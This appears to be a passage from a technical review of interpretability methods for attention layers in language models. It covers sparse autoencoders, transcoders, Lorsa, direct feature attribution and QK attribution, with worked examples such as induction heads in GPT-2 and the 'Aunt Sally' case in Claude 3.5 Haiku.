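Later SAEs for larger models have had a problem with dead features, which never activate. Wang and colleagues count a feature as dead if it is inactive on 10 million tokens. They found that the Llama Scope SAEs for attention outputs had many more dead features than most of the SAEs for MLP outputs or the residual stream.

They think this is because attention outputs occupy fewer dimensions than the vector has. To measure this, they used the effective rank. They took the singular values $\sigma_k$ of a large set of activations, which measure how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and computed

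$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

The effective rank ranges from 1, when the activations vary in only one direction, to 4,096, when they vary equally in all directions. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the maximum, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Results were similar in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. Much of the compression comes from the output matrix, which nearly cancels some directions.

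SAE training usually starts from random feature directions, so attention outputs hardly vary along many of them. Wang and colleagues started all features inside the subspace that contains most of the variation. They also used an optimiser that doesn't update a feature's parameters while the feature is inactive. For an SAE with a million features on Llama 3.1 8B, the two changes together reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% and lowered reconstruction error. An older method, which adds a term to the training loss to revive dead features, also left few of them dead, but the revived features contributed little to the reconstruction. The number of live features therefore isn't a good measure of quality by itself. Low-rank attention outputs and dead features are strongly correlated, but Wang and colleagues leave open how one would cause the other.

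### Multi-token transcoders

An SAE on attention outputs represents information after the heads have moved it between tokens. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to learn features that include the movement too. They describe their results as preliminary, to be treated like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Their method extends the transcoder. An ordinary transcoder, as the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* defines it, takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output through a layer of sparse features. A multi-token transcoder does this for attention, in three steps. An encoder like that of an SAE computes feature activations $f_m(x_j)$ at every source position. Each feature then combines the original heads' attention patterns using its own learned weights $\ell_{mh}$, and this combined pattern carries its activation to other positions.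 Finally, a decoder turns the activations that arrive at position $i$ into an output vector:

$$\bar{A}^m_{ij} = \sum_h \ell_{mh} A^h_{ij}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_m \left(\sum_{j \le i} \bar{A}^m_{ij}\, f_m(x_j)\right) d_m$$

The weights $\ell_{mh}$ can be negative, so a feature can add information from the current token and subtract information from the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues often saw this pattern but are unsure what it is for.

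They trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. To test whether features need multiple heads, they trained a version in which each feature could use only one. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They treat this as moderate evidence that attention layers spread features over several heads. The experiment compares two kinds of transcoder, so it doesn't show how much a multi-token transcoder improves on an SAE.

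Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer these features to those of an attention SAE because one can see where a feature's information comes from as well as where it arrives, and because each feature has fixed head weights. However, training needs whole texts instead of single positions, and the transcoder uses the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

Another of their experiments suggests that one layer may be too small a unit for learning features. They trained a separate SAE on the value vectors of each of layers 4 and 10, and a joint SAE on both layers together. The joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features for the same error, so the two layers seem to share some features.

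### Low-rank sparse attention

He and colleagues replaced the whole attention layer with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), the layer of many narrow heads that they used to look for attention units. Lorsa learns its own attention patterns. Each unit $u$ reads one direction $w_u$ at every source position, averages the results with its pattern, and writes along one direction $d_u$:

$$z_i^u = \sum_{j \le i} A^u_{ij}\, \left(w_u^\top x_j\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{u\, \in\, \text{top } K} z_i^u\, d_u$$

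At each position, Lorsa keeps only the $K$ units with the largest $z$. It had about 6,000 units per layer with $K = 64$ for the small model Pythia-160M, and about 32,000 with $K = 128$ for Llama 3.1 8B. Training minimises the squared difference between Lorsa's output and that of the original layer.

Ideally each unit would have its own simple attention pattern, but reconstruction became much worse when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads. He and colleagues therefore kept the full number of dimensions and let groups of 64 or 128 units share one pattern to limit the number of parameters. Lorsa still has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces (512 million versus 64 million per layer in Llama).

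Lorsa can show how a model picks out information. When Llama processes "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Another three units identify 62 in the same way.

To compare the interpretability of Lorsa and SAEs, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write an explanation for each Lorsa unit or SAE feature and then use it to predict activations. In 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. Lorsa's reconstruction error was higher than that of an SAE of the same size, but this comparison slightly favours the SAE, which receives the vector it has to reproduce. Most Lorsa units were also inactive, although Wang and colleagues later sharply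 reduced the proportion with their initialisation method.

The figure of about a quarter of units being spread over several original heads may be too low. The detailed count in the paper's appendix comes to about half, with a quarter of the units drawing mainly on two heads and another quarter on three or more. Lorsa's attention patterns also differ from the original model's. Fixing them to the original patterns raised the unexplained variance from about 11% to 12.4%, so explaining where a Lorsa unit attends may not explain where the original model attends.

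### One behaviour split into many features

Luger and colleagues object that attention SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all use features with a rank-one output, meaning that each feature writes along a single direction and only the amount varies. This works well for a head with several unrelated behaviours, because different features can capture them. It also works for a feature spread over several heads, because their outputs add up to one direction.

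Rank-one outputs work less well for copying. A head that copies whatever token it attends to has to write in a different direction for each token, or at least for each group of similar tokens. A method with rank-one outputs therefore has to split this behaviour among many features, even if the head does the same thing every time. The hundreds of induction features that Kissane and colleagues found, including one for "board", may be an example of this. Lorsa also has separate units for induction on "you", on last names and on abbreviations. Luger and colleagues suggest that such behaviours might be easier to understand as single units with many output directions.

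Jermyn and colleagues tried to remedy this by training rank-one features and then grouping those that use the heads in similar proportions. Induction features clustered strongly. The team had thought there might be many small clusters for simple associations and a few large ones for copying, but they found a smooth range of sizes instead. Grouping features therefore requires an arbitrary decision about where one behaviour ends and the next begins.

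Units with many output directions would bring new problems, because researchers have little experience interpreting them. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps select answers to multiple-choice questions and seems more generally to copy content the model has marked as relevant. Their best guess is that the two are a single behaviour, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test the description on new texts.

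### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the model's weight matrices instead of its activations. They write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction $v_c$ of its input and writes one direction $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. A second network estimates how important each piece is for every token, from 0 to 1. Training lowers these estimates so that as few pieces as possible count as important. Removing the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, must also not change the model's predictions much. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimiser chooses to disrupt the predictions as much as possible.

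Testing combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either alone changes the output, so both should count as important. Testing combinations also prevents the method from learning many narrow pieces for the same mechanism, because unimportant copies would distort the output whenever they were switched back on. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders for the same model's MLPs, the number of live features grew almost in proportion to the number available.

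The small model had 67 million parameters and four layers. On average, 205 pieces were important at each position, about 2% of those in use. With all the pieces present, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important ones, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition also failed under stronger attacks. After 160 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the predictions were almost unrelated to the original model's.

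The method is interesting for attention because a piece can extend over all heads in a layer, and most pieces do. In layer 1, one head attended mainly to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece and one key piece that together produced this behaviour. When they removed the pair's contribution to the attention scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in several other heads too, which is good evidence that the heads share the behaviour. The example probably doesn't meet the standard of Luger and colleagues, because the main head was easy to recognise by itself. They want an example that is hard to understand from any single head but clear when several are considered together, and as of May 2026 they knew of none in a real language model.

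Each piece writes in only one direction, so a behaviour like copying would still need many pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues have a way of grouping pieces into larger components, but they rarely used it.

### Making the attention itself sparse

One can also change the model so that there is less to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training existing models with a gate on every connection between two tokens. The gate is open with a probability that depends on the query and key, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero:

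$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\left(\text{sigmoid}(q_i^\top k_j)\right), \qquad \text{weight}_{ij} = G_{ij} A_{ij}$$

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen limit. The penalty on open gates increases when the loss is under the limit and decreases when it is over. The gated weights no longer have to sum to one, so a head with nothing to retrieve can close all its gates instead of attending to the first token.

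GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and the larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens, so it kept fewer than ten connections per head in a whole passage. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25, and both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. On the tasks that Draye and colleagues studied, explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components. In a task that required copying a sequence of letters, the remaining heads in GPT-2 showed clear induction patterns.

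The drawback is that retraining changes the model. Draye and colleagues also trained the sparse models to match the originals' predictions, but two models can make the same predictions in different ways. If a sparse model copies letters with a handful of induction heads, the original may use the same heads along with many others, or depend on them much less. To find out, someone would have to intervene on those heads in the original model.

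## Tracing a feature back to heads and source tokens

An SAE trained on the combined output of a layer's heads doesn't assign its features to particular heads. Kissane and colleagues use two calculations to link features to heads. Weight-based head attribution estimates which heads usually write a feature, using only the SAE's learned weights. Direct feature attribution (DFA) uses the activations on one prompt to calculate how much each head, or each source token, contributed to the feature there.

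### Which heads usually write a feature

Each head has its own block of entries in the combined vector, so a feature's decoder direction $d_m$ splits into one slice per head. The weight-based attribution of feature $m$ to head $h$ is the length of that head's slice divided by the sum of the lengths of all the slices:

$$\rho_m^h = \frac{\lVert d_m^h \rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_m^{h'} \rVert}$$

In a layer with two heads and slices of length 0.8 and 0.6, the scores would be 0.57 and 0.43. In a layer with many heads, even a dominant head can have a modest score. For example, if a feature direction of length 1 has one slice of length 0.9 and eleven other heads share the rest equally, each of their slices is about 0.13 long. The main head then scores only 0.38, although its slice makes up 81% of the direction's squared length. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking heads than for measuring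 each head's share of the feature.

The decoder direction is also the same for every prompt. If one head produces a feature in computer code and another produces it in ordinary prose, the direction has to be a compromise between the two, and the scores can't show which head produced the feature on a given prompt.

Even so, the scores can predict behaviour well. An earlier post by the same team, *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), used them to search a small two-layer model for induction features. The team already knew that head 1.6 (layer 1, head 6, both counted from zero) was an induction head. They selected the 586 features with a score of at least 0.6 for this head and checked whether each one became active only when its sequence repeated. For 450 of them, this held in more than 60% of the cases checked, compared with 3 of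 500 features with scores below 0.1. When the team replaced the output of head 1.6 with its average, 443 of the 450 features turned off.

### Which heads and tokens supplied it on one prompt

DFA starts from the encoder. Before the ReLU, a feature's value is the dot product of its encoder weights $w_m$ with the combined vector, plus a bias $b_m$. Cutting both vectors into one block per head gives a sum over heads:

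$$f_m^{\text{pre}} = b_m + \sum_h (w_m^h)^\top z_i^h$$

Each term in this sum is one head's contribution, or DFA by head. Since $z_i^h$ is itself a weighted average of value vectors, each term splits again by source position:

$$f_m^{\text{pre}} = b_m + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, (w_m^h)^\top v_j^h$$

Adding up the terms for one position over all heads gives DFA by source position. Each term is the product of an attention weight and a projection, $(w_m^h)^\top v_j^h$, which measures how well the value vector at position $j$ matches the encoder weights for that head's output. The projection can be negative, unlike the attention weight.

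Consider an invented feature in a layer with two heads and a text of three tokens. The feature's bias is −0.2.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1: attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Head 1: projection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Head 1: contribution | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Head 2: attention weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Head 2: projection | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | |
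| Head 2: contribution | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.1 |
| Both heads: contribution | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.7 |

The heads contribute 0.8 and −0.1, and adding the bias gives an activation of 0.5. The largest attention weight in the table, 0.8 from head 2 to token 3, belongs to the only connection that lowers the feature's activation. Someone who saw only the two attention patterns and the active feature might well have concluded that this connection made the feature active.

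### The ReLU objection

If we remove head 1 by setting its output to zero, the remaining terms are −0.1 and −0.2. They sum to −0.3, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the activation falls by only 0.5 even though the head contributed 0.8. Removing head 2 instead raises the activation from 0.5 to 0.6, as expected from its contribution of −0.1, because the value before the ReLU stays positive.

A commenter on the original post was unsure whether each head's contribution to a feature's activation could be found, because the activation is the output of a ReLU, which isn't linear. The team replied that they always split the pre-ReLU value into contributions from each head. This value is a linear function of the heads' outputs, and it equals the activation whenever the feature is active.

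The reply justifies the arithmetic, but the contributions still don't predict what happens when someone removes a head. Suppose two heads each contribute 0.4 and the bias is −0.5, so the activation is 0.3. Removing either head turns the feature off, which lowers the activation by 0.3. The effects of the two removals add up to twice the activation, so they can't serve as shares of it. DFA gives shares that add up, but a head's share doesn't show whether the feature would have stayed active without that head.

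In newer SAEs, removing a head can also lower a feature by more than the head contributed. With JumpReLU, if a feature has a threshold of 0.4 and a value of 0.5, removing a head that contributed only 0.15 turns the feature off, lowering it from 0.5 to 0. With TopK, a feature can turn off because other features overtake it. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), which traces features in image models, therefore treats contributions as linear only when the target feature is among those selected.

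### Reading contributions over many texts

To summarise DFA over a dataset, Kissane and colleagues square every contribution and calculate what fraction of the total comes from each head or type of source token. They call this the fraction of variance explained. For the "board" induction feature, head 1.6 accounted for 94% over 10 million tokens. Most of the total came from source tokens that were themselves "board", and their share rose to over 99.9% when the feature's activation was above 5. The head therefore copies information from an earlier "board", as expected of an induction head.

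Another feature in the same model is active in questions that begin with "Which". Three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the total, and all three mainly used information from "Which" tokens. But in one text with two such tokens, head 1.7 attended mostly to the more recent one, while head 1.3 attended about equally to both. The researchers were unsure whether the heads perform the same operation or whether the SAE has merged several slightly different ones. DFA can't settle this because it would add up the contributions the same way in either case.

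DFA by source position can also distinguish features that become active at the same place in a text. For example, induction features and duplicate-token features are both active on the second occurrence of a word. In layer 3 of GPT-2 small, duplicate-token features draw mainly on the first occurrence, whereas induction features draw on the token after it. However, a source token that raises a feature's activation does not necessarily make any word more likely. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, earlier occurrences of a word activate suppression features, which lower the probability of that word.

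The two kinds of attribution usually agree about which heads matter, but *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* reports an exception. For the "Which" feature, DFA indicated head 1.5 was important, but the decoder weights did not. The team called this an anomaly they didn't fully understand, and the commenter who had asked about the ReLU suggested that the ReLU might be the cause.

Another plausible cause is that the SAE learns its encoder and decoder weights separately. The decoder has to reproduce what the heads wrote, while the encoder only has to detect when the feature is present, so the encoder can rely on a head's output even if the feature's decoder direction hardly involves that head. The summary over a dataset may also exaggerate some heads, because it squares contributions without first subtracting their mean. A head that adds the same amount on every token would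 look important even though it has no effect on when the feature activates. DFA is the better choice for a question about a single prompt because it is exact for that prompt.

### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues surveyed the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, using weight-based attribution to choose ten features per head for an annotator to inspect. In 14 heads (9.7%), all ten features were related, so these heads may have a single role. In another eight, all but one or two of the features fitted one theme, and in four, the features fell into two groups. The remaining 118 heads (82%) had more mixed features.

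The estimate that at least 90% of the heads have multiple roles comes from counting every head except the 14 candidates. Treating the eight near misses as single-role heads too lowers the estimate to 85%.

Kissane and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound because a head's top ten features might all belong to its most prominent role and miss the others. That concern is fair, but the annotator could also have divided roles too finely. All ten features of head 5.10 track the context of a text, but the annotator counted several roles because some of the contexts were unrelated. Someone who counted "tracking context" as one role would have added this head to the 14. The ranking also favours features that a single head writes almost alone, so the survey is a poor guide to behaviours that several heads produce together.

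The survey recovered roles that researchers had already found by other methods. Eight of the top ten features for head 3.0, a known duplicate-token head, were about repeated tokens. All of the top ten for head 4.11 were consistent with a head that attends to the previous token.

The top features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in a text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. To check this without an SAE, the researchers wrote artificial texts for each task, removed the output of each head in layer 10 in turn, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Removing head 10.2 worsened predictions the most on both tasks. This confirms that the head is involved in two tasks that seem to have little in common, so its mixed features were not just an artefact of the SAE. The check compared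 only heads in layer 10, and it doesn't establish how much of either task head 10.2 performs.

A similar test on head 1.6 of the two-layer model showed that it isn't purely an induction head. One feature predicts variable names in code. On tokens where this feature was active, removing head 1.6 raised the average loss from 0.26 to 0.77, while removing another head in the layer hardly changed it.

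### Two induction heads in one layer

Language models often have several induction heads, and it wasn't clear why. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues noticed that the features with the highest scores for head 5.1 were active mainly where at least two tokens in a row had been repeated. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", the head helps predict "C". This is called long-prefix induction. In short-prefix induction, one repeated token is enough, so a later "B" by itself leads to the prediction "C".

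The hypothesis that head 5.1 specialises in long prefixes came from the SAE features, but the team tested it without them. They measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that induction would predict next. On random sequences with repeats of different lengths, head 5.1's score rose from below 0.3 with a one-token prefix to above 0.7 with longer ones. Head 5.5's score was already about 0.7 with a one-token prefix and rose less.

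They then took real examples of long-prefix induction from the training data and replaced one token with a random one, so that only one token of the prefix still matched. The average induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

This is strong evidence that the two heads attend to tokens under different conditions. The results from the random sequences, the edited texts and a sample of ordinary text all support this. When a head gave a token a weight above 0.3, head 5.1 was mostly responding to long prefixes and head 5.5 to short ones. The specialisation may not be universal, because earlier researchers found long-prefix induction in both of the induction heads they studied in a two-layer model.

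Neither attribution method can show how the two heads in this example differ, though both can help researchers find out. Both heads copy the token that followed an earlier match, so their contributions to an induction feature can look alike. They differ in when they attend, which depends on their QK circuits. Weight-based attribution helped only by identifying a set of features for each head, and the researchers had to read the texts that activated those features to notice the difference.

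### Recursive DFA

DFA by source position shows which token supplied a feature, but the residual vector at that token may contain information from many places. Recursive DFA, which Kissane and colleagues introduced in the same paper, repeats the calculation to follow the information further back. It freezes the attention patterns and layer normalisation's scaling factors, so everything between one attention layer and the residual stream before it is linear.

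The method needs a second SAE, trained on the residual stream, to split the vector at the source token into features. If residual feature $n$ has direction $d_n$ and activation $f_n(x_j)$ at position $j$, its contribution to attention feature $m$ at position $i$ is

$$\sum_h A_{ij}^h\, \frac{f_n(x_j)}{s_j}\, (w_m^h)^\top W_V^h\, d_n$$

where $s_j$ is the frozen scaling factor. (The other steps of layer normalisation are linear, and one can absorb them into $W_V$.) The reconstruction error of the residual SAE gets a contribution of its own, so the terms still add up.

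Multiplying each term of the residual stream (the embeddings and the outputs of earlier attention and MLP layers) by the residual feature's encoder weights gives that term's share of the feature. If an earlier attention layer has a large share, its SAE can split that share into features, and one of these becomes the new target. The source token becomes the new query position, and the calculation starts again.

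In the text "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", the team traced a layer 3 attention feature that was active on "She" back to "anda", the second token of "Amanda". The residual features that the head layer used from that token included one for names ending in "anda" and one for the name "Amanda".

A longer trace started from a layer 10 feature at the end of "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The largest contributions came from "is" (0.52) and "friend" (0.31), while "Dave" contributed only 0.11. The first token of the input, a frequent attention sink, contributed −0.27, which is a good reason to include sinks in the calculation. The researchers traced one of the residual features at "is" back to layer 2 and found an attention feature that is active just after "Dave". They concluded that the model had carried information about Dave to the end of the sentence through "is".

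The path from "Dave" to "is" to the last token exists, but it is only a small part of the explanation, and a reader who saw it alone could easily overestimate its contribution. At "is", the reconstruction error contributed the most, at 0.13. The residual feature that the team followed contributed 0.06, or about 12% of what came from that token. The largest contribution to this feature came from the MLP in layer 5, ahead of the attention output in layer 2.

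The trace stops at an MLP because MLP neurons apply a nonlinear function to their inputs. If two inputs activate a neuron together but neither does so alone, there's no exact way to divide the neuron's output between them. Freezing which neurons are active helps less than freezing does for attention, because a single SAE feature may depend on thousands of neurons, and the list of contributions would be too long to understand.

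### Going through MLPs with transcoders

Transcoders get around this problem by replacing the MLP with a layer of sparse features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes how to trace a feature backwards through transcoders and attention heads. The direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one through the residual stream is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. The dot product is fixed after training, so only the activation depends on the prompt.

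To go back through an attention head, the method multiplies the later feature's encoder direction by the transpose of the head's OV matrix. This gives a new direction to compare with the residual stream at the source token, and the search continues from there. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses the same idea to measure how much one earlier token contributes through one head to a transcoder feature in the same or a later layer. If $e$ is the feature's encoder direction and normalisation is frozen, the contribution is

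$$A_{ij}^h\, e^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$$

This is DFA by head and source token again, but for a feature outside the attention layer.

A transcoder only approximates the MLP it replaces, so the results include a new error term. The results are also valid only for inputs close to the prompt being analysed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies transcoders to a Gemma 3 model that reads both images and text, freezes the ReLUs, attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for one input. If that input changes enough, different features become active and the calculated contributions no longer apply.

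### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Every form of DFA takes the attention pattern as given, so a head's contribution can understate how much it mattered where the head attended. In the invented example, head 2 contributed only −0.1. If its weight of 0.8 had gone to token 1 instead of token 3, it would have contributed 0.5, and the feature's activation would have been 1.1 instead of 0.5.

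Freezing the pattern also hides the influence of the query token. In the "board" example, the head attends to the earlier "board" because it came after "black", which is also the current token. DFA correctly attributes almost all of the feature's activation to the earlier "board", because the head copied its information from there. The current "black" led the head to that position, but DFA attributes activation to it only if the head also attends to it and copies something relevant from it.

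*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* reports an experiment that edited a text so that the "board" feature was no longer active, then swapped activations between the original and edited versions to see which ones the feature needed. It needed the output of head 0.2, which attends to the previous token. In the usual account of induction, such a head records at "board" that the preceding token was "black", and this record determines where the induction head attends. Head 0.2 therefore probably influences the feature partly through the induction head's attention pattern. DFA would miss this part of the influence because it keeps the pattern frozen.

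Newer methods that go through MLPs have the same limitation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) combines transcoders with frozen attention patterns and notes that the direct effects it calculates are exact but don't include the features' effects on those patterns. Explaining the patterns themselves requires decomposing the attention scores.

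## Explaining why a head attended to a token

An attention score is linear in each of two residual vectors, one at the query position and one at the key position. If an SAE decomposes both vectors into sums of features, multiplying out the two sums gives the score as a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. Their earlier method froze attention patterns, as DFA does, and on many prompts it showed little more than that the model had copied a word from the position where it appeared.

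The calculation needs an SAE for the residual stream that enters the attention layer. At query position $i$ and key position $j$, this SAE gives

$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(x_i)\, d_m + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n f_n(x_j)\, d_n + b + \varepsilon_j$$

where $b$ is the decoder's constant offset and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Putting both into $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ and multiplying out gives

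$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\; d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n \;+\; \sum_m f_m(x_i)\; d_m^\top W_{QK}\, b \;+\; \sum_n f_n(x_j)\; b^\top W_{QK}\, d_n \;+\; b^\top W_{QK}\, b \;+\; E_{ij}$$

where $E_{ij}$ collects every term with an error on at least one side.

The number $d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n$ measures how strongly the head matches feature $m$ in a query with feature $n$ in a key, and it is the same on every prompt. Multiplying it by the two features' activations gives the pair's contribution to the attention score. If the number is 0.5 and the activations are 2 and 3, the pair adds 3. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing. With 50 active features at each position there are 2,500 pairs, so researchers sort them by the size of their contributions and examine the largest.

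Only one kind of bias term affects where the head attends. A key feature that interacts with the query-side bias raises a token's score for every query, so the head tends to attend more to tokens with that feature. A query feature that interacts with the key-side bias adds the same amount to the score of every key. The softmax ignores amounts that all keys share, so this term has no effect even when it is large.

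### Normalisation and position

In models with layer normalisation, Kamath and colleagues first pass the feature directions through a linearised version of the normalisation and include any constant it adds in the bias. Like DFA, this treats the scaling factor as fixed, although removing a feature would change it slightly.

Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to position, is more awkward. Only the difference between the two rotations survives in the score:

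$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j$$

The interaction between two features now depends on how far apart their tokens are. The same pair might raise the score of the previous token but have no effect on the score of a token a hundred places back, even if no feature at either token encodes position. The key-side bias terms are also no longer the same for every key.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) describe a tracing method called ACC++ that keeps a single matrix $W_{QK}$ for each head. They move the rotation and any bias in the query and key formulas into the residual vectors. This requires query and key matrices that can be safely inverted within the head's own dimensions, a condition they checked in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The head then needs only one decomposition for all distances,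 although the vectors that go into it differ by position.

### Competition between keys

Suppose a head's attention scores are 3 for key A and 2 for key B. The softmax gives A 73% of the attention and B 27%. One feature pair occurs at both keys and contributes 2 to each score. A second pair occurs only at A and contributes the remaining 1.

The second pair is the reason A gets more attention than B. Without it, both keys would score 2 and get half the attention each. If the shared pair were removed instead, the scores would be 1 and 0, and A would still get 73%, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The shared pair would still come first in a list sorted by size, because it contributes two thirds of A's score.

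If we add a key C that has neither pair and scores 0, the weights become 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Removing the shared pair changes them to 58%, 21% and 21%, so this pair does help explain why the head attended to A rather than C. To explain the attention to A, we therefore have to specify which other keys we are comparing A with.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that QK attribution doesn't explain this competition. It gives the terms for every key, including negative ones, but researchers have to search these by hand for the ones that lowered a competing key's score. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A's keys higher scores. Someone who studies one query and one key at a time would never see the rule, and Luger and colleagues don't know how common such rules are.

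A simple correction is to subtract the competitors' average. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, call the result relative attention. With $n$ keys it is

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j' \neq j} s_{ij'}$$

This is still linear, so one can divide it among features just like the score. In the example with two keys, the shared pair correctly contributes 0 to A's relative attention and the second pair 1. With C added, each pair contributes 1.

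However, the average counts every competitor equally, while the softmax depends mostly on the strongest. If we replace C with 98 keys that each score −5, they get only about 2% of the attention in total but dominate the average. The shared pair's contribution to A's relative attention then rises to 1.98, compared with 1 for the second pair. Yet removing the shared pair would lower A's weight only from 71% to 62%, while removing the second pair would lower it to 48%.

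### "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". If this is ordinary induction, an earlier head marks "Sally" as the token after "Aunt", and an induction head at the second "Aunt" uses that mark to attend to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution to examine both steps.

For the second step, they found a small set of heads that carried information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". These heads' scores came from two kinds of match, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles.

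In the first step, the scores of the heads that carried "Aunt" to the first "Sally" came mostly from "first name" features in the query and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. This is less like the textbook version, in which a head attends to the previous position whatever is there. If a text contained several people with titles, the feature match alone would not pick out the nearest title, so position presumably matters too, but Kamath and colleagues left it out of this analysis.

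To test the second step, they selected the 3% to 10% of the model's heads that carried most of the information between the two tokens (those with the highest head loadings). They then scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only when computing these heads' keys. They left the values unchanged, so any change in the answer had to come from where the edited heads attended. With the features removed, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

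That is strong evidence that the model's answer depended on this match. The number of heads involved is less certain. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by editing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that without the freeze, later heads start attending to "Sally" when the edited heads stop.

A longer prompt shows that an attention score can combine several matches. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features in the query interacted with "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" features on both sides interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak, so the score combined at least two separate matches, and a single label for the head would have left one out. The query-side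 bias also interacted with general features for names, so these heads seem to attend more to names regardless of the query.

In another case, Haiku completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" (big). Kamath and colleagues had suspected that certain heads turn a concept into its opposite, but couldn't explain why those heads would be active on this prompt. QK attribution pointed to "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. Weakening the "opposite" features made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" (small) or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible", which suggests that the edit removed the inversion but left the topic intact. Weakening the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

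### The multiple-choice question

Before they could test the idea, Kamath and colleagues hypothesized that in the World War II question the model copies the letter "B" onto the token "1945", where a "correct answer" feature is also active. A head at the end of the prompt would match that feature, attend to "1945" and copy the letter from there. Later heads could then use the letter to attend to the "B" token itself.

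The attributions supported the central part of this. In the heads that attended to option B, "correct answer" features in the key interacted with the bias in the query, so these heads always favour correct answers. They also interacted with query features for contexts in which the model has to answer a multiple-choice question, which made the preference stronger. The bias term matters here because it differs between keys, raising the score of the option that carries the "correct answer" features but not the scores of the other two.

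The interventions again changed only the keys. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B, in some cases also adding them to option A or C. They edited all the tokens from the content of one answer up to the content of the next, because the relevant information may not be on the year alone. They think the resulting changes in the model's answer confirm the mechanism.

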